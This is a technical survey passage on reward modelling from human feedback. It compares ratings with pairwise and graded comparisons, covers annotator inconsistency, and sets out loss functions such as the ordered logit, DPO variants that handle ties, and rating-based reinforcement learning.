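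Ratings and comparisons contradicted each other more often when the two responses were close in quality. Annotators' explanations suggest that, on such pairs, whether they rate or compare can affect which aspect of the responses they focus on. In one case, annotators who compared the responses preferred a dense one because the other was dull, while those who rated them marked the dense one down because it was dense and didn't follow the instructions.

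The protocol also affected which policy looked better. The team trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. They then measured how often the picks beat responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the ratings-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 5.3 percentage points and the comparison-trained one raised it by 11.2. When people judged by rating, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, so the comparison-trained model's clear lead disappeared. The ratings-trained model's small lead under ratings could be chance, because a win rate measured on 553 instructions has a sampling error of about two points.

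*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI judges newer than GPT-3.5-Turbo also give single answers scores that conflict with their pairwise choices. It also found that people's comparisons of complex, high-quality answers were often inconsistent and sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. However, different annotators saw the two orders of each pair, so some of this inconsistency is disagreement between people.

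Agreement between annotators may depend more on how close the responses are in quality than on whether people rate or compare them. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared each of 400 pairs of responses for dementia caregiving. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78 when the newly trained model was paired with a clearly weaker one and 0.43 when it was paired with GPT-5.4, a close rival. Ratings can also agree very well. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. But correlation rises with the spread of quality in the sample, so a high correlation does not guarantee that annotators would order close pairs reliably.

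### Whether there is a preference to record

So far, error has meant a deviation from the annotator's actual preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Psychologists have also known since 1971 that people may choose A over B but give B the higher rating.

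To look for this in alignment data, they searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for model responses on a 100-point scale, for annotators who had scored nearly the same material twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, so many of the others may reflect real differences. The team then studied the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. They judged whether each response was clearly good, clearly bad, mixed or subjective, meaning that reasonable people could disagree about it, and used this along with other features to infer why the score had changed:

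- Clearly good: they usually inferred that the annotator had no real preference. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
- Clearly bad: a middling or high score pointed to careless reading or confusion about the task. One response merely repeated the user's message and received both 91 and 50.
- Mixed or subjective: they inferred a preference built on the spot. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

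By this reading, 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, 14 a preference built on the spot, 4 a measurement failure and 1 a real but unsettled view. The cases with no preference included all 18 with greetings and other small talk and 7 of the 8 factual ones. They included none of the 18 about opinions, values or requested pieces of work. The researchers considered the type of content when they assigned the causes, which partly explains this pattern. The 44 cases contain only inconsistent scores, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people rate clearly good responses consistently.

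Still, annotators using a 100-point scale are expected to distinguish among acceptable greetings, which they may have no reason to do. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest leaving such exchanges out of preference data or asking only whether the response is acceptable.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are. When the same annotator rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. To compare annotators' consistency, the team divided the variance of each person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. This corrects for how widely each person spreads their scores, and a lower ratio means more similar ratings within a theme. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful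 on average than the other half did, and filtering out annotators with high ratios changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

The ratio may not measure inconsistency, though, because prompts on the same theme can differ in severity. The team expected different ratings for two prompts about cruelty to a cat, one of them more graphic. An annotator who distinguishes between them gets a higher ratio than one who gives both 100. Both datasets also consist of ratings, so neither shows that the same people would have been more consistent if they had made comparisons instead.

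### Combining ratings from several people

Averaging over annotators reduces their independent errors, but it can waste some of the detail in a fine scale. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, and converted the answers to five-point and two-point scales. They then used the answers of a few people in one half of the group to predict the distribution of answers in the other half.

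The simple method pulled the observed share of each answer towards a prior guess. The alternative, a model trained on other questions, matched the simple method with 44% fewer people on the five-point scale and 54% fewer on the 11-point scale. It had almost no advantage on the two-point scale.

This is because the simple method discards information. To estimate what share of a population would answer 3 or lower, it counts only how many sampled answers are 3 or lower and how many are higher, so it treats a 4 and a 5 the same. A trained model can learn that low answers are less likely in the rest of the population when the sample contains several 5s than when it contains several 4s.

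Applying this to preference data would require many annotators per item, at least for training. Kagrecha and colleagues collected their own data because popular alignment datasets had too few annotators or too few levels. They also made their coarser scales by converting the 11-point answers, and the Mechanical Turk experiments showed that converted answers can differ in accuracy from direct ones.

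### When a noisier rating is worth more

Even if ratings are noisier, each one carries more information than a choice. Shah and colleagues analyzed this trade-off for $n$ judgments of $d$ items. If a rating equals the item's true quality plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the average squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$. For comparisons they used the Thurstone model, which resembles Bradley-Terry but has normal noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_o$. The error is $d\sigma_o^2/n$ times a factor that depends on the range of qualities relative to the noise. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on the two noise levels and the range of qualities, not on the number of items or judgments.

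Their theorem bounds the factor too loosely to locate the threshold. With qualities between $-1$ and $1$ and $\sigma_o = 1$, the factor lies between 0.00002 and 10,000. A case with only two responses is easier to calculate.

Suppose 400 annotators read both responses, whose true qualities differ by $\Delta$. If each annotator rates both with a noise of 1, the rating gap has a noise of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, and the average gap has a standard error of $1.41/\sqrt{400} = 0.071$. If each annotator instead chooses between them, assume the perceived difference has a noise of 1, which is less than that of the rating gap. A share $p = \Phi(\Delta)$ then picks the better response, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The estimate of $\Delta$ from the observed share has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/400}\,/\,\varphi(\Delta)$, where $\varphi$ is the slope of $\Phi$.

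| True difference $\Delta$ | Wrong order, one choice | Wrong order, one pair of ratings | Standard error, 400 choices | Standard error, 400 pairs of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 36% | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 16% | 24% | 0.075 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 0.138 | 0.071 |

At a difference of 2, a pair of ratings gives the wrong order more than three times as often as a choice, but the ratings measure the distance about twice as precisely. Almost everyone picks the same response, so choices would need nearly four times as many annotators to match that precision. For the close pair, choices give the wrong order less often and also measure the distance more precisely. If the budget is 400 single ratings instead of 400 pairs, the ratings' standard error rises to 0.100, which is still lower than that of choices at a difference of 2 but no longer at 1. The calculation assumes that the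 scale is fine enough for rounding not to matter and that the amount of noise in the choices is known. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this noise is the same for every pair of responses.

Ratings do less well on real data. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the Mechanical Turk tasks. Comparisons had lower squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Ratings had lower error only for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two kinds of answer were about equally noisy and the difference was well within the margin of error. Comparisons ordered the items better in all three tasks. Shah and colleagues advise developers to try both methods on a few items with known answers and measure the noise in each before choosing one.

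## Graded comparisons and ties

Pairwise choices order close responses more reliably than ratings do, but ratings measure large differences better. A graded comparison is meant to combine these strengths by having the annotator choose between two responses and say how much better the preferred one is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues offered six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" through "slightly better" to "Response 2 is much better". Annotators agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.878 after the team kept the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs whose judgments still differed by more than two levels or averaged to no preference. The remaining grades are more consistent partly because this filtering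 removed the hardest pairs.

### Three changes to the Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry loss has no place for a grade, so developers have added one by hand. With $\Delta$ for the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, they have used a margin loss, a scaled loss and a soft-label loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

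$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The margin loss comes from Meta's Llama 2. Afsharrad and colleagues report that Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. Researchers at Apple used soft labels, in which $p$ might be 0.95 for the strongest grade and 0.75 for "slightly better".

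The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart, measured by how fast the loss falls as $\Delta$ grows. A negative number means the loss pulls the rewards together.

| Loss | Slightly better, $\Delta = 0$ | Much better, $\Delta = 0$ | Slightly better, $\Delta = 2$ | Much better, $\Delta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin, $m$ = 1 or 3 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
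| Scaled, $m$ = 1 or 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft label, $p$ = 0.75 or 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.07 |

The margin loss treats a grade as a minimum difference between the two items in a pair. It suits an annotator who says "much better" only when they perceive a difference above 3, and "slightly better" only when they perceive one above 1. But it sets no maximum, so it keeps pushing a "slightly better" pair apart after the difference has passed 1.

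The scaled loss weights each pair by the strength of the preference, without setting a distance between the two rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that a weight of 3 works like including the same pair three times in the data, so one "much better" counts as much as three "slightly better" judgments. Suppose one annotator finds $y_1$ much better than $y_2$ and two others find $y_2$ slightly better. The total weights are then 3 for $y_1$ and 2 for $y_2$, and the loss is lowest when the model gives $y_1$ a 60% chance of winning, although most of the annotators preferred $y_2$.

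Only the soft-label loss has a finite target for every grade. The loss is lowest at $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 2.94 for "much better" and 1.10 for "slightly better". Using this loss treats the grade as a prediction of how many people would make the same choice, so it equates the strength of a preference with agreement about it. Whitfill and Slocum's example of an obvious spelling error counts against this, because people can agree on which response is better while preferring it only slightly.

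Tests have not settled which loss is best. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models, which scored 91.5% on RewardBench with either the plain or the margin loss and 92.7% with the scaled loss. When they started from a model already trained on ratings, the scores were 92.7% with the plain loss, 93.0% with the margin loss and 93.7% with the scaled loss. Afsharrad and colleagues used the same dataset with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the margin loss did better than the scaled loss, at 80.2% against 75.7%.

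### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Every one of these margins, weights and probabilities is a guess, and developers have to guess again for a scale with different grades. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data, using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Suppose an annotator perceives the true reward difference $s$ plus some noise $\varepsilon$, and thresholds divide the line of possible differences into intervals, one for each grade. The annotator gives the grade whose interval contains $s + \varepsilon$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of the grade between thresholds $a$ and $b$ is

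$$P(a < s + \varepsilon < b) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

This is the ordered logit model. With a single threshold at zero, the annotator has only two options and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model. Seven levels, including a tie, need six thresholds. If these lie at plus and minus 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the true difference is 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Grade of $y_1$ against $y_2$ | Perceived difference | Probability |
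|---|---|---|
| Much worse | below −2.5 | 0.029 |
| Worse | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.047 |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 |
| Better | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.195 |
| Much better | above 2.5 | 0.182 |

The true difference is at the midpoint of the "slightly better" interval, yet only about a quarter of annotators would give that grade. A fifth would call the pair a tie, and 18% would prefer the worse response. Annotators can therefore disagree widely about grades even if they all use the same thresholds.

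The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded grade, and training adjusts the rewards and the thresholds together. For a "slightly better" pair, the push is 0.44 at a difference of 0, zero at a difference of 1, and −0.44 at a difference of 2, so training raises differences that are too small for this grade and lowers those that are too large. "Much better" has no upper threshold, so its probability is $\sigma(s - 2.5)$ and its loss equals the margin loss with a margin of 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues also tried an all-threshold loss, which does not model probabilities. It adds a penalty for each threshold that the reward difference is on the wrong side of, so an error of three levels is penalized more than an error of one.

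In the symmetric version of the model, the thresholds for preferring Response 1 mirror those for preferring Response 2. The asymmetric version learns all six separately because people may hesitate more to praise strongly than to criticize strongly. This is a poor reason, since "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" praises one response and criticizes the other. Only the order in which annotators see the responses could make the thresholds unequal. *HelpSteer2-Preference* may contain a small order effect, since annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, but stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The symmetric version scored higher in 10 of 12 tests.

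When the thresholds are learned, training can lower the loss by scaling up all rewards and thresholds, without learning anything about the responses. In the example above, the loss for a "slightly better" label is 1.41. Multiplying all rewards and thresholds by ten makes the difference 10 and the interval 5 to 15, which raises the label's probability to 0.987 and lowers the loss to 0.013. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair lies in the correct interval, such scaling always lowers the loss, so no finite solution minimizes it. Pairs in the wrong interval discourage scaling because their loss grows with it, but a large model can fit most of its training data, which leaves few such pairs. In a run on HelpSteer3, the thresholds kept growing until training stopped.

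The remedy is to regularize the thresholds by adding a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of their squares. This also limits the rewards, since most reward differences have to stay between thresholds that can no longer move far. The thresholds settled early in training with $\lambda = 1$, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ they jumped between plateaus before settling. The team excluded models saved during the jumps because their rewards were unreliable.

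### How much the learned thresholds help

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models on two datasets with each loss. These are the average RewardBench scores, in percent, with the symmetric ordered logit in the last column:

| Model and dataset | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | **84.3** |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 | 74.9 | **80.0** | 69.4 | 77.9 |
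| Zephyr-7B, HelpSteer2 | 76.8 | 78.1 | **80.7** | 76.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | **80.7** |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer3 | 72.7 | **75.6** | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, HelpSteer3 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | **76.4** |

The ordered logit beat all the simpler losses in three of the six settings, and in four of the six on RM-Bench. Its advantage may be that it never does very badly, whereas each simpler loss does well in some settings and poorly in others.

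Each score comes from a single training run. In another experiment, the team moved a share of the HelpSteer2 grades one level up or down at random and retrained the Llama model. The RewardBench score was 84.3% with no grades moved, 82.8% with a quarter moved, 80.8% with three quarters moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. More noise did not steadily lower the score, so differences of two or three points between losses may be due to chance. Exact grades also seem to matter little for doing well on RewardBench. Replacing grades with random ones lowered the score far more, to 75.7% when half of them were replaced.

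On RewardBench, the Llama model scored the rejected response higher in 282 cases with the ordered logit and in 433 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. In these cases, the rejected response's reward exceeded the chosen one's by an average of 0.501 with the ordered logit and 3.827 with plain Bradley-Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordered logit errs mainly on ambiguous pairs and with little confidence. The lower number of errors is good evidence for using grades in this setting, but their smaller size is not. Regularization keeps all the ordered logit model's rewards on a small scale, so large errors are hardly possible. Dividing every reward of the plain model by 7.6 would shrink its average error to the same size without changing the order of any two responses. A fair test would compare the size of each model's errors with its typical reward difference.

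The ordered logit can also predict the grade itself. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact level for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. Always predicting a tie would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs, the share in this dataset that average to no preference, and within one level for about 55%. Exact accuracy on the training pairs was 60.2%, so much of what the model had learned about grades did not carry over to new pairs. Results were better on HelpSteer3, with about 55% exact and 85% within one level.

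To check whether the thresholds have to be learned during training, the team also trained reward models with the simpler losses and fitted thresholds afterwards. Exact accuracy was 11 to 16%, which is worse than always predicting a tie. Reward differences are probably larger on the training pairs than on new ones, so thresholds fitted to the training pairs would be too far apart. If so, fitting them on held-out pairs could recover some of the lost accuracy. The loss with learned thresholds would also work in DPO, with the implicit reward in place of $r$, but Afsharrad and colleagues left testing this for future work.

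### The tie as the middle level

In the ordered logit model, a tie is the middle level, and a tied pair trains the reward model to give the two responses similar rewards. Developers often discard ties. For DPO training of Llama 3, Meta kept only the pairs in which annotators had called the chosen response better or significantly better. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to use the ties instead, with two statistical models that are more than fifty years old.

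Rao and Kupper assumed in 1967 that people cannot perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. If $d$ is the reward difference between $y_1$ and $y_2$, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(y_2 \succ y_1) = \sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is the ordered logit with three levels. Its formula for a win is again the margin loss, so a constant margin amounts to assuming that annotators may declare ties and then leaving the ties out of the data.

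Davidson started in 1970 from a different requirement, that ties should not disturb the ratio of wins to losses. In the Bradley-Terry model this ratio is $e^d$. Davidson kept it and made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\, P(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how common ties are. At $\nu = 1$ the formula has a simple interpretation. The win probability equals $\sigma(d/2)^2$, as if the annotator judged the pair twice, with each judgment following the Bradley-Terry model at half the difference, and declared a tie whenever the two judgments conflicted. A Rao-Kupper tie means that the annotator sees no difference, while a Davidson tie can also come from conflicting impressions. Chen and colleagues chose the parameters so that equally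 good responses tie half the time, which makes $\alpha = \log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\nu = 1$:

| True difference $d$ | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 71%, 25%, 4% | 53%, 39%, 7% |
| 4 | 95%, 5%, 1% | 78%, 21%, 1% |

Replacing $d$ with the difference in implicit rewards gives two variants of DPO, DPO-RK and DPO-D. A pair with a clear winner increases the difference, as in ordinary DPO, and a tied pair pulls it towards zero. All implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so a tied pair has no effect until training on other pairs has moved its two rewards apart. At a difference of 2, the pull is 0.67 in DPO-RK and 0.23 in DPO-D.

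To get tied pairs for translation, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the results with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries, they trained a model with DPO and, for each prompt, used the pair with the smallest difference in implicit reward as the tie. Adding tied pairs to the training data made ordinary DPO perform worse. With the same tied pairs added, DPO-RK and DPO-D performed about as well as ordinary DPO did on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

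The greatest effect was on how the policies treated new pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs gave tied pairs an average difference in implicit reward of 0.7, but with a standard deviation of 13.2. It therefore preferred one of two nearly equal translations with near certainty, and not always the slightly better one. With DPO-RK, the standard deviation was 1.3. When the team used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort new pairs into clear and tied, DPO-RK recognized 72% of the ties and ordinary DPO 33%. However, DPO-RK recognized fewer of the clear pairs, 75% compared with 87%.

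However, no person judged these ties. Two translations with equal BLEURT scores may differ in ways a reader would notice. BLEURT also measured the final quality of the translations.

### When annotators must choose between equals

Many datasets contain no ties because annotators had no way to record one. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens if people perceive ties as Rao and Kupper described but have to pick a winner anyway. They assume that people then pick at random, so half of the ties become wins for each side. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices finds a difference $\hat{d}$ that is too small:

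$$\hat{d} = d + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)\,e^{-d}}{1 + \theta^2 + 2\theta\, e^{-d}}, \qquad \theta = e^{\alpha}$$

With $\theta = 3$, the value Chen and colleagues used, and a true difference of 2, the better response wins 71% of comparisons and ties 25%, as the table above shows. Counting each tie as half a win gives 83%, which corresponds to a difference of 1.61 under the Bradley-Terry model. A true difference of 0.5 shrinks to 0.38. The error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 here, so it is proportionally largest for close pairs. These lose about a quarter of their difference with $\theta = 3$ and about two thirds with $\theta = 10$.

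The better response still gets more than half of the choices, so the order of the responses stays correct and the bias matters only to methods that need the distances between them. The bias also depends on the assumption that people pick at random when two responses seem equal, which *HelpSteer2-Preference* gives some reason to doubt. Its annotators often agreed on a winner even when the responses had equal helpfulness scores, so they probably perceived a small difference. If people always follow the small difference they perceive, their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the bias disappears.

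Liu, Ge and Zhu correct for the bias with an offset inside the loss, much like a margin. On an Anthropic dialogue dataset, the correction raised a 160-million-parameter model's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs from 53.3% to 60.4%. A larger model trained with the correction won 54 to 56% of its decided comparisons with ordinary DPO. These improvements do not confirm the theory. It predicts that the bias leaves the order of responses intact, so the higher ranking accuracy must have another cause.

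They also asked two large language models whether the responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 found 3,553 (about 2%). In Bansal and colleagues' study, people called 31% of the pairs equal. The two studies used different responses, but a gap this large suggests that the number of ties depends heavily on who judges and how the question is worded.

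### Whether finer grades carry more information

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, prove that graded comparisons are better than plain choices if the grades satisfy one condition, which they name after the "wisdom of the crowd". They convert each grade to a number between 0 and 1, with 1 for "better", 0.5 for "same" and 0 for "worse". The condition is that, for any pair of responses, the annotators' average equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. Annotators don't each have to know this share, as long as their errors cancel out.

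Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. If annotators must pick one response, 80% of the labels are 1 and 20% are 0, for an average of 0.8. If they can also say "same", the labels could be 60% 1 and 40% 0.5, which has the same average. If they can also say "slightly better", worth 0.75, the labels could be 20% 1 and 80% 0.75, which again averages 0.8. The variance of a single label falls from 0.16 to 0.06 to 0.01. Training with the soft-label loss therefore has the same target rewards in each case, but finer grades make the labels less noisy. The formal result is that Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of models can fit random noise, is never higher for graded labels than for plain choices. Lower complexity gives a better guarantee for new data, though not a lower error in every case.

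To test this, the team had a 27-billion-parameter reward model score about 80,000 pairs, treated its scores as the truth, and drew artificial labels that satisfy the condition. Small reward models trained on these labels had the following accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
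| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie to the two choices, and the other grades added less than a point. On held-out pairs from the original dataset, even exact probabilities improved accuracy by only about half a point over plain choices.

A second experiment varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the total number fixed. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend up to a share of 75%. Gemma scored 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied and 82.4% with three quarters. But the ties made the models less overconfident. Gemma's average loss, measured against the true probabilities, fell from 6.48 with no ties to 0.60 with a quarter. Both models failed when every pair was tied, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

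Liu, Pan and colleagues consider the Rao-Kupper model needlessly complicated for reward modeling. A reward model has to score responses, not predict how often people will declare a tie. A soft label of 0.5 already pulls the rewards of two tied responses together without an extra parameter.

The average grade from real annotators may not match the share of people who prefer a response. If everyone mildly prefers the same response and says "slightly better", the average is 0.75, but the share who prefer it is 1. The paper therefore suggests that instructions define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer the response. This would make the grades suitable for the soft-label loss, but annotators would then be estimating how many people agree instead of judging how much better the response is.

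Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove nearly the opposite, that throwing the grades away can make a ranking more accurate. In their model, an annotator compares two items whose true qualities differ by $\gamma$ and gives a grade $k$ between $-K$ and $K$, with no ties allowed. The probability of each grade is

$$P(k) \propto e^{\,\phi(\operatorname{sign}(k)\,\gamma)\, +\, \psi(k)}$$

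where $\phi$ is an increasing function that makes the better item more likely to win, and $\psi$, which is the same for $k$ and $-k$, sets how common each strength is. They compare two ways of ranking the items: adding up the grades, and counting wins. As the number of judgments of each pair grows, both methods find the right order, but the chance of error falls so much faster for counting wins that it becomes negligible beside that of adding grades.

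The theorem follows from the formula's strong assumption that the quality difference $\gamma$ affects only which item wins. Once the winner is known, the probability of "much better" rather than "slightly better" depends on $\psi$ alone, and is the same for nearly equal items as for very different ones. The grades in this model therefore contain no information about quality, and adding them up gives some votes more weight than others at random. A method could ignore the grades and do as well as if they had never been collected.

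The ordered logit model assumes instead that larger differences between responses produce stronger grades. Suppose 73% of annotators would choose the better response, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 1. If the strength of the grade is random, with "slightly better", "better" and "much better" equally common, adding grades needs about 21% more judgments to be as reliable as counting wins. If the grades follow the ordered logit with thresholds at plus and minus 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, counting wins needs about 22% more judgments to be as reliable as adding grades. At a difference of 3, the two methods are about equally reliable even under the ordered logit, because nearly everyone picks the better response.

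Xu and colleagues ran a test on real movie ratings from the MovieLens dataset. They treated the difference between a person's ratings of two movies as a graded comparison. For each pair of movies, they used 70% of the people to decide which movie was better, then checked how often the other 30% agreed. Counting wins predicted these preferences significantly better than adding up the rating differences. However, the test only measured agreement with the majority's preference, which is exactly what counting wins estimates. If a minority loves a movie that the majority finds slightly worse than another, adding the differences may pick the minority's favorite because its average rating is higher, and this would count as an error in the test.

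In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, stronger grades tended to go with larger differences in helpfulness scores. Of the pairs that annotators graded "slightly better", 58.0% had scores one point apart, while 93.4% of those graded "much better" had scores three or four points apart. The same people gave the scores and the grades in one sitting, so they may have matched one to the other. Even so, such a close match is hard to reconcile with grades that are independent of quality. The scaled loss also gives strong grades more weight, and the theorem is a better argument against it when several annotators judge each pair and some use "much better" more freely than others.

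## Turning ratings of single responses into a reward

A reward model can learn from each rated response separately, without the second response to the same prompt that a graded comparison requires. Developers can treat the rating as a number, a class or an ordered level, and this choice affects what the model learns.

### Three readings of a 5

Suppose an annotator rates a response 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. If we treat the 5 as a number, it is a target for the reward $r$, and the usual loss is the squared error, $(r-5)^2$. A prediction of 2 gives a loss of 9, and a prediction of 4 gives a loss of 1. Treating ratings as numbers assumes that the levels are equally spaced.

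If we treat the 5 as a class, the five possible ratings are categories with no order. The model assigns each class a probability, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded class. A model that puts 60% on class 2 and 10% on each of the others has a loss of $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30. If it puts the 60% on class 4 instead, the loss is still 2.30, even though 4 is closer to 5.

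If developers treat the 5 as an ordered level, they can use the ordered logit model for single responses. With thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the probability of a 5 is $\sigma(r-4.5)$, and the loss is its negative logarithm. Developers can also look only at how the prediction ranks among the rewards for other responses. Suppose the model gives four other responses, rated 1 to 4, rewards of 1.1, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.9. If it predicts 2 for the response rated 5, that response ranks three places too low and the responses rated 2, 3 and 4 each rank one place too high, so the average squared rank error is $(9+1+1+1+0)/5 = 2.4$.

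| Reading | Loss | Prediction of 2 | Prediction of 4 | Prediction of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Squared error | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Class | Cross-entropy | 2.30 | 2.30 | impossible |
| Ordered level | Ordered logit | 2.58 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Ordered level | Squared rank error | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

Numbers are comparable only within a row. Squared error penalizes a prediction of 7 for overshooting the target, but neither ordinal loss does, because 5 is the highest level.

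Training with squared error gives two responses rated 5 the same target, so it does not push their rewards apart as a forced choice would. The reward also has a meaning for a single response. On the scale that Wang and colleagues used, 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful, and the regression model's predictions usually stay in that range. Their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.65 to the responses in RewardBench, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be a chosen response as a rejected one. A developer can therefore set a threshold to discard every response below an acceptable quality with the regression model, but not with the Bradley-Terry model.

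### Rating-based reinforcement learning

Two methods that treat ratings as ordered levels come from robotics. In White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, people watch clips of a simulated robot, one or two seconds long, and rate each clip, for example as bad, neutral or good. The reward model, however, gives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ to every single step, where $s_t$ is the robot's situation and $a_t$ its action. The method therefore adds up the rewards over the segment that the clip shows:

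$$\hat{R} = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t-1}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. The method then rescales these sums, called returns, so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Boundaries $0 = B_0 \le B_1 \le \dots \le B_n = 1$ divide this range into $n$ classes. For a segment with rescaled return $R$, the probability that a person chooses class $i$ is

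$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

The product in the exponent is negative only for the class whose two boundaries $R$ lies between, which makes that class the most probable. Choosing a larger $k$ means assuming a more consistent annotator. The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log Q_i$ for the recorded class $i$.

With five equally wide classes and $k = 30$, the loss for a segment that a person put in the top class is 11.3 if $R$ is 0.3 (the middle of the second-lowest class), 1.7 if $R$ is 0.7 and 0.27 if $R$ is 0.9. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, this loss takes the order of the classes into account, because all five probabilities depend on the same number $R$.

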